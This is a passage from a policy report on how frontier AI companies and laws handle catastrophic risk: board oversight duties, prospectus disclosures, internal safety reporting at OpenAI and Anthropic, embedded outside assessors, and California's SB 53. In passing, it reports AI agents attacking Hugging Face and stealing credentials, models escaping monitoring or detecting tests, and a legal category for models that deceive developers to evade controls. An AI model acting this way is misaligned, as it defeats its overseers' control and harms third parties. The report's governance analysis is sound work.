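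The Boeing decision is unusually close to the complaint about AI companies. The judge said that a general process for managing risk did not excuse the directors from monitoring the danger that could kill their customers, and did not need a law specific to airplanes to say so. The safety of AI models is probably mission critical too at a company that sells little else. This is less clear at Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

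Suppose the engineer's memo never reached her company's board, and an agent later caused a disaster through the gap she had described. A shareholder suing the directors would have a good case if they had no regular way of hearing about model safety. He would probably lose if they had a safety committee that met every quarter but never saw the memo. He would also probably lose if the directors read the memo, discussed it and made a bad decision, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith.

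Most of these shareholder suits fail before anyone tests the evidence. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders usually have to show that at least half the directors couldn't fairly decide whether the company should sue. They must show this with specific facts before they can question anyone under oath. They can ask to inspect the company's records first, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited such requests to formal documents such as board minutes, so an engineer's memo in an internal channel would often be out of reach.

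Directors' duty of oversight has a gap similar to the one in whistleblower law. Courts have been reluctant to extend the duty from lawbreaking to business risks, however large, so directors who overlook a lawful danger are less likely to be held liable. After hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into thousands of its customers' systems, shareholders accused its directors of neglecting cybersecurity. In 2022 a Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds but dismissed the suit, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law.

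In 2023, a Delaware court established that executives have an oversight duty as well. Shareholders in that case had accused the former head of HR at McDonald's of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The executives who received the two OpenAI employees' warnings would presumably owe the same duty, but a shareholder would still have to prove bad faith.

The duty exists to protect the company and its shareholders, so compensation goes to the company and not to the people it harmed. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. That requirement is of limited help to outsiders because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so these decisions don't apply to it.

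### What companies tell investors

Listed companies disclose their risks in annual reports, and companies going public do so in a prospectus. AI has appeared in these documents for years. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet warned that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might hurt its brands and revenue.

Warnings of catastrophe are more recent. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 and filed it publicly on October 26. Its first annual report isn't due until 2027. SpaceX listed in June and devoted about 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages to risk factors, a much smaller share than in Anthropic's. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, so the public can't read its filing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Sam Altman had signaled by the end of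 September that OpenAI would not go ahead.

Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors about its business, but it also contains some information that an engineer, a regulator or a rival could use. The company conceded that models may detect when someone is testing them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (2026). It also wrote that a model may develop abilities in training that nobody notices until after its release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reports that the company told investors it can't guarantee its safeguards are adequate.

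But the draft gave no figure for safety spending and Anthropic described the work only as "resource-intensive". The company said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Without a spending figure, an investor can't tell whether the effort is growing as fast as the risks on the list.

Readers disagree about how alarming the document is. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that it describes "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue that could affect all of society. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Zvi thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating most alignment problems as prosaic, and trying to sound as much like a normal company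 as possible.

Securities law pushes companies toward candor. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, since investors find it hard to sue over a danger they were warned about. Readers learn little from a long list about which risks are likely. Securities law also doesn't require a company to act on a danger it has accurately disclosed. Investors who dislike the risk can sell their shares, but the people who might be harmed can't avoid it that way.

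### What a separate category might cost

Some critics think a separate category would do damage even if the hazard is real, partly by excusing the companies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, call the Hugging Face attack a conventional failure of safeguards and see no evidence that the agents couldn't have been controlled. Federal and state authorities are already investigating, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Nguyen and colleagues want these inquiries to start with who set the goals, loosened the rules and resumed the tests. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved may end up building the company's defense for it.

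That is good advice for deciding who should pay. It doesn't replace the inquiry METR wants into how training shaped the agents' behavior, but investigators can pursue both. A legislature that creates a separate category for AI can also make companies strictly liable within it, which would leave them with fewer excuses than they have now.

A separate safety team might also have no power. Everyone else can treat safety as the team's job, and executives can point to the team without listening to it. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power. But BP did no better with nobody senior in charge of process safety at its refineries. Safety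 seems to depend on whether somebody can stop a test, control a budget and speak to the board. A company can give those powers to a separate team, to an ordinary manager, or to neither.

Critics also fear that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI is harming today, such as the families in the chatbot suits. But in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. California's legislature addressed both in its 2025 session, passing SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. The ordinary-risk position doesn't favor neglecting present harms either. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend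 to laws against harms such as deepfakes or misinformation. Inside a company, the two kinds of work may compete for staff time, because an engineer who spends the month testing for bioweapons isn't improving the response to suicidal users. No public figures show how companies divide that time.

Another objection is that the companies would write the definitions. They know the most about their models, they already publish their own safety frameworks, and they can lobby for a definition of catastrophe so narrow that it rarely applies. Large companies might also want broad rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Both dangers are serious, but ordinary law doesn't avoid them. In a negligence case, a court often measures a company's conduct against the custom of its industry, and in frontier AI only a handful of companies set that custom. Judges can reject a custom as too lax, as one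 did in 1932 when he held the owners of two tugboats liable for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them. Legislators can likewise reject a company's proposed definition, and they can do so before an accident.

The most practical objection to handling AI risk separately is that it duplicates work. In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, advises organizations to include AI risks in their enterprise risk management and to handle them together with related risks such as cybersecurity and privacy. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company with separate processes would have had one team investigating the stolen login credentials and another investigating the agents that stole them, and each would have needed the other's findings. News of the agents' messages already failed to get from OpenAI's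 engineers to the leaders who needed it, and involving more departments could easily have created more places for it to get stuck.

A known weakness of integration, illustrated by the Boeing case, is that a committee overseeing every risk may spend its time on the frequent ones. NIST anticipated some of this. Under the same framework, organizations should stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. The framework counts harm to people and society as well as to the organization. An executive who cites NIST in favor of integration should therefore accept a rule for catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on what the risk would cost the company.

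*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a similar division. Standards, audits and liability would govern most uses of AI, such as coding assistants and customer service. Extreme applications would get extra measures, including capability thresholds, staged release and a means of shutting the system down. Both approaches require somebody to decide which risks are extreme, which is hard because the company's monitoring software may look routine until an agent escapes.

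A company could handle the engineer's memo this way without creating a new department. It could list the monitoring gap with its other risks, so that security, legal and safety staff all see it. The risk's owner would be someone other than the head of testing, and would have the authority to halt the test and a duty to report to the board if anyone overruled the halt.

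## How AI companies separate safety from HR and legal work

A company that wants to keep technical warnings from becoming personnel or legal cases has to decide who receives them, who investigates them, and who can stop a test or a release. It also has to decide whom employees may tell outside the company and what to tell employees about the outcome of their warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to show how they settled most of these questions. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less.

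### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety in the workplace. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, such as a concern about weak monitoring, even if nobody has broken a rule. Employees can therefore use the policy to report the lawful dangers that section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code leaves out. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) drew a similar line between alleged misconduct and concerns about business or policy decisions.

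At OpenAI, an investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security leads the investigation of a credible misconduct allegation, often with HR. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest, and normally gives the employee an update within 30 days. The investigator decides whether anyone broke a law or a policy.

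At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to Compliance staff, who consult technical experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If so, Compliance can leave the decision with them. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and the policy contains no deadline for it. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended and describes the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

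The two safety bodies have expertise and authority that Compliance lacks. The Safety Advisory Group consists of senior staff who review test results and safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities and advise OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. But under the policy, Compliance decides which concerns these bodies need to see.

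### Reports of non-compliance at Anthropic

Anthropic's published procedure, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework. Employees can report anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who doesn't work under him. If the report is about the officer himself, a director must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must be told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

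The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves releases and interprets ambiguous passages in the policy. An employee who reports that a model was released too early may therefore be complaining to the officer about the officer's own decision. The employee can send the report to someone else, but the officer might still be the one who decides whether the release breached the policy.

The officer and the chief executive normally decide together whether Anthropic has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

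AIWI notes that the reporting procedure covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles lawbreaking and other misconduct under policies it had not published. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised procedure with more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic 2026). The informal route should help because few engineers know a long policy well enough to identify which part of it someone broke.

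This procedure doesn't cover dangers that breach no commitment. The engineer's memo might still qualify if Anthropic had described its monitoring in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, because the company promises to keep its practices in line with those reports or disclose the changes. She could report a deviation if Anthropic had written that it records every action of an agent under test, but not if it had written only that it monitors tests appropriately.

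### The five companies compared

When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Google about its whistleblowing policies, Google pointed to its public code of conduct and several internal policies (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). xAI told the institute in July 2025 that it had an unpublished policy that applied only to its own employees (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). In January 2026, by AIWI's count, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its whole whistleblowing policy.

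In the table, "not published" means the company has no public procedure for AI safety concerns on that point. The entries on releases for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a concern? | Managers, Compliance or an anonymous line | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | Channels in Google's general code of conduct | Not published | Unpublished policy |
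| Who looks into it? | Compliance, with technical experts | The company, which doesn't name the investigators | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Who can stop a release? | Senior leaders or the board's safety committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust | A corporate governance body, for models that reach a danger threshold | A leadership team | An owner for each major risk, with unclear authority |
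| Whom may employees tell outside? | Any government authority, without telling OpenAI first | The public, without revealing secrets; METR's team on site | Authorities, where the law protects it | Authorities, where the law protects it | Authorities, where the law protects it |
| What does the employee learn? | That the review has ended, and sometimes the outcome | No promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not published | Not published | Not published |

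The companies may have procedures despite the empty entries. California has required large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel since January 2026, so all five presumably have one. But an employee choosing between two job offers can't compare the procedures, and a legislator can't judge their quality.

### The engineer's memo under OpenAI's policy

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI. Her memo is about weak monitoring, so it is an AI safety concern even though no rule sets a minimum for monitoring. OpenAI wants employees to raise concerns first through ordinary discussion at work, which is roughly what she did when she posted the memo in an internal channel. If the head of testing ignores her, she can take her concern to Compliance.

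When an employee raises a safety concern, compliance staff can't judge what an agent could do from the test machines, so they look for an expert. The person who knows most about the tests is the head of testing, whose decision she is criticizing. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before a misconduct investigation, but its policy doesn't mention such a check for a safety review. The head of testing could explain that he weighed the risk and chose to go ahead. Compliance could then reasonably find that the right person had made the decision with enough information, and tell her that the review was over, even though the software would still record only one action in twenty.

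Meanwhile, the head of testing complains about her use of the word "reckless". OpenAI doesn't count purely interpersonal disputes as misconduct, which should rule out most complaints about tone. But if he calls it bullying, he has alleged misconduct, and OpenAI assigns an investigator, quickly acknowledges the complaint and sets a 30-day target. It could therefore finish reviewing her behavior before it finishes reviewing the monitoring.

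The engineer could also get a formal investigation by accusing him of intentionally violating a safety policy. The rules therefore give employees an incentive to describe a weak safeguard as somebody's wrongdoing. She can't honestly accuse him of that, because he didn't violate any policy.

She could also get into trouble for how she sent the memo. OpenAI lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so if she had sent the same two pages to a colleague on Signal, the security team could have opened a file on her. OpenAI has good reasons for that rule, and it objected to the use of Signal when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. But the rule covers warnings as well as leaks, so an employee who sends a warning this way has to defend herself while trying to get someone to read it.

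Employees may take misconduct reports to the legal department, and a company's lawyers can claim legal privilege over what they find. According to AIWI, OpenAI has not ruled out using privilege to shield its investigations.

OpenAI could fix most of these problems without creating a new department. It could require a review by an expert who doesn't work for the person whose decision is in question. When the decision concerns an ongoing test, OpenAI could set a deadline of a few days for the review and let the reviewer pause the test in the meantime.

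### Three lines of defense

Jonas Schuett, who led the 2023 survey of experts on AI companies' practices, has proposed a more general solution. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he suggests that AI companies adopt a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is common in banks. Applied to an AI company, it looks roughly like this:

1. Research and product teams form the first line. They find and reduce the risks of their own work, so they aren't independent of it. They fail when a deadline matters more to them than a safeguard, or when they assume that somebody else will catch their mistakes.

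2. Specialists in safety, risk, compliance and law form the second line. They set standards, advise the teams and challenge their decisions. They need managers and budgets that the teams they check don't control. They fail if the teams withhold information or can simply overrule them.

3. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two lines work and report to the board, so they need to be independent of all management. A common safeguard is to let only the board appoint or dismiss the head of audit. They fail if executives influence what they examine, or if they don't understand the technology.

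Schuett argues for the third line at greater length in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He thinks auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on people who can recognize a bad practice.

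Auditors would treat the engineer's memo differently than Compliance would. They could sample past tests, compare how many actions the agents took with how many the software recorded, and ask who had approved the difference. They might find the gap even if the engineer had never written the memo. But audits happen every few months or years, so an employee worried about a test running tonight needs somebody in the second line who can stop it.

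Many banks had three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had made them feel safer than they were. Staff in the first line had the information and the bonuses, and the people who were supposed to challenge them often had less standing. An AI company could easily have the same problem, since its most respected employees tend to be those who build the models.

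OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements only partly match the three-lines model. OpenAI's Compliance staff and Safety Advisory Group belong to the second line, and its Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, to which a third line would report. OpenAI's published policy doesn't give internal auditors a role in reviewing safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the second line, which is meant to check decisions, but also helps decide on releases. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The third-party review doesn't assess results, so a company could pass it after approving a dangerous model, as long as it followed the procedures.

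In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Companies seldom volunteer such admissions, so Anthropic deserves some credit, but it chose what to examine and assessed the results itself.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

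Auditors employed by a company have limited independence, so companies have also begun to give third-party assessors access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early attempt to compare several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR wrote that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

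Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organizations agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, so readers of the summary cannot judge how much is missing.

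The right to publish became the main dispute that autumn. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that assessors should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that an assessor could pass secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the assessors and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

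РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers said that the edits kept their main conclusions.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architectures.

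Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors at a level between these two can publish without approval but don't get the access an employee has.

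The three researchers at OpenAI had warned about designs that are harder to monitor. METR can test how much of a model's reasoning is readable, but because information about architectures is excluded, it might not learn that Anthropic was planning a less readable design until a trained model existed. Privileged information is also excluded, so if Anthropic's lawyers ran the inquiry into an accident, they could keep its findings from METR.

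Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop what it is doing. METR has an agreement with Anthropic and a right to publish. It can't stop a test, though its reports can embarrass the company, and directors or legislators may act on them.

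METR's reviews also tend to come after the decision. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic shares a risk report with outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. METR published its reviews of two parts of the August 2026 report on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board sees a report, which would make their criticism much more useful.

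### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's November 16 agreements are with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that Apollo will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

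In September Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for assessors, but the agreements give them less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complains that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticizes are public.

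Under Apollo's terms, its six researchers may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Zvi, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The engineer therefore couldn't use Apollo as a confidential channel, whereas at Anthropic she could walk over to METR's desks.

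OpenAI has a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because an assessor who publishes an employee's mistaken claim could do unfair damage. The approved list of employees is harder to defend, because those most worth hearing may be the ones nobody thought to include. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and disclose every limit on access.

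Zvi calls the four organizations credible choices and welcomes the work, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what auditors mostly do.

### The White House Accord

All five companies in the table have promised to submit to some outside check. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors note that Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

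The three elements are sensible and resemble what listed companies already do for their accounts. But the law also defines what a financial auditor must check, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The Accord doesn't specify how an assessment should work, so a company could satisfy it by giving METR the same access as an employee or by arranging a six-week study of one set of tests. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the Accord. РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for assessors from company reprisals.

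### Ratings and results

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates how open each company is about its whistleblowing policy and whether its contracts could stop staff from speaking about safety. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 on contracts because it explicitly states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0, according to AIWI. A score of 0 means that the company has disclosed no such protection, not that it has punished anyone.

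AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy in more detail and found that, besides lacking an assurance about privilege, it doesn't clearly separate the people who handle reports from lawyers, HR and executives. AIWI also found that the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise. It explains that most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss employees at will, so employees may be unable to enforce a promise in an internal policy unless the company says otherwise. It adds that, by one count, over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most employees report internally first. AIWI campaigns for stronger policies, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check its criticisms against OpenAI's text.

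Neither rating measures whether a warning leads to a fix. The campaign described in *Publish your whistleblowing policies* asks companies to publish their policies first, and then to publish reports on how well their systems perform. No frontier AI company has published how many safety concerns its channel receives, how quickly an engineer examines them or how many lead to a change.

Outsiders can learn little about the reporting channels from the cases that have become public. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring did reach executives, so a better reporting line would only have delivered the same message to the same people. Rules that also sent the warning to somebody with the authority to stop the tests might have helped, but nobody can learn from one case how often that would work. Successful warnings are even harder to count, since a company that fixes a fault quietly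 has no reason to announce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already hold much of the necessary information. OpenAI's Compliance staff track every concern, and Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates. Both could publish totals without naming anyone. A low number of reports could mean that a company has few problems or that its employees don't trust the channel. A company could learn more by planting a harmless fault in a test, asking an engineer to report it, and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can stop the test.

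## How laws mark off catastrophic AI risk

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their reporting policies at any time unless a law stops them. Such a law has to define the dangers and companies it covers precisely enough for a court to apply the definitions. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the European Union regulates what it calls systemic risk, and Congress has several bills before it.

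### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

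Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than its computation, which companies rarely publish. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to meet all of these conditions:

1. It is foreseeable and material, and a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.

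2. At least 51 people would die or be seriously hurt, or the property damage would exceed $1 billion.

3. The harm would come from a single incident.

4. In that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

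The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

Legislators chose these thresholds without deriving them from any measurement. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its damage threshold at $500 million, and New York's legislature at first chose 100 casualties. Under California's current law, the cutoff falls between 50 and 51 deaths.

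A company doesn't have to report a catastrophic risk as such to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It has to report a critical safety incident, which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury;

- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;

- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;

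- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public has no right to see the 15-day report, which needs only the incident's date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use.

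Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They choose most of the framework's content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), called the approach "very light-touch" because developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A large developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement about it or fails to report an incident can owe up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. Only the Attorney General, and not a victim such as Hugging Face, can sue for the penalty.

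### Which employees may report a danger

SB 53 partly fills a gap in California's general whistleblower law by protecting some reports of dangers that break no law. It protects a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside assessors such as METR.

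It is unclear exactly who the definition covers. LawAI notes that a court could read it broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

SB 53 also protects other employees indirectly. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protected any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to depart from its own framework or mislead the public about it, so any employee can now report such violations to the government or a manager and be protected. LawAI considers this expansion of what people can report SB 53's major success.

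Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. OpenAI's published policy has no such timetable for safety concerns. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she was sincere but had weak grounds, and the company found out who she was, it could punish her without violating this part of the law.

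An employee who sues under SB 53 has the same favorable burden of proof as under section 1102.5. She can recover her legal fees, and a judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also argues that the remedies are unclear, so employees will have to litigate over what they can recover.

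### The late amendments

The bill was stronger until shortly before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which include the following:

| | Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
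| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories without actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Contractors' loss of protection matters because AI companies often hire them to evaluate models and attack them in tests, so they may see a danger before permanent staff do. LawAI notes that organizations that evaluate models have no protection either.

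According to the committee, the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed it, and several others would have opposed it without amendments. Anthropic supported it. The San Francisco Public Press found letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper soon after the bill passed that he couldn't recall many details of the amendments. According to the newspaper, his spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions, but Wiener's office declined to say who was responsible for individual edits.

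Lobbying therefore probably explains some of the narrowing, though nobody has shown who asked for the change to contractors' coverage. Wiener also had an obvious reason to compromise, since Newsom had vetoed his previous bill. The limit to covered employees can also be defended on the merits, because people whose job is to assess these risks are more likely to be right about them, so their reports should waste less of the Attorney General's time. But this doesn't explain why the law leaves out contractors who do the same job.

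### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for the laws in New York and Illinois. The three laws are most alike in how they define a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that the definitions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are identical to California's.

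New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, it covers roughly the same companies as SB 53 but gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The legislature dropped a proposed requirement for yearly outside audits before passing the bill.

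With a uniform definition, companies don't have to classify the same event three ways, but an incident that one of these laws doesn't cover won't be covered by the others either. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict whom officials may tell about companies' assessments of their internal models. They argue that this information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency in Illinois, because the federal government would have to deal with a threat to national security.

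New York and Illinois differ from California mainly in their ordinary employment law, which already protects people who report substantial and specific dangers, even ones far from catastrophic. New York's law also covers many contractors, whom SB 53, California's AI law, leaves out. An engineer in Manhattan may therefore be better protected by New York's general employment law than an engineer in San Francisco is by SB 53.

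### Systemic risk in the European Union

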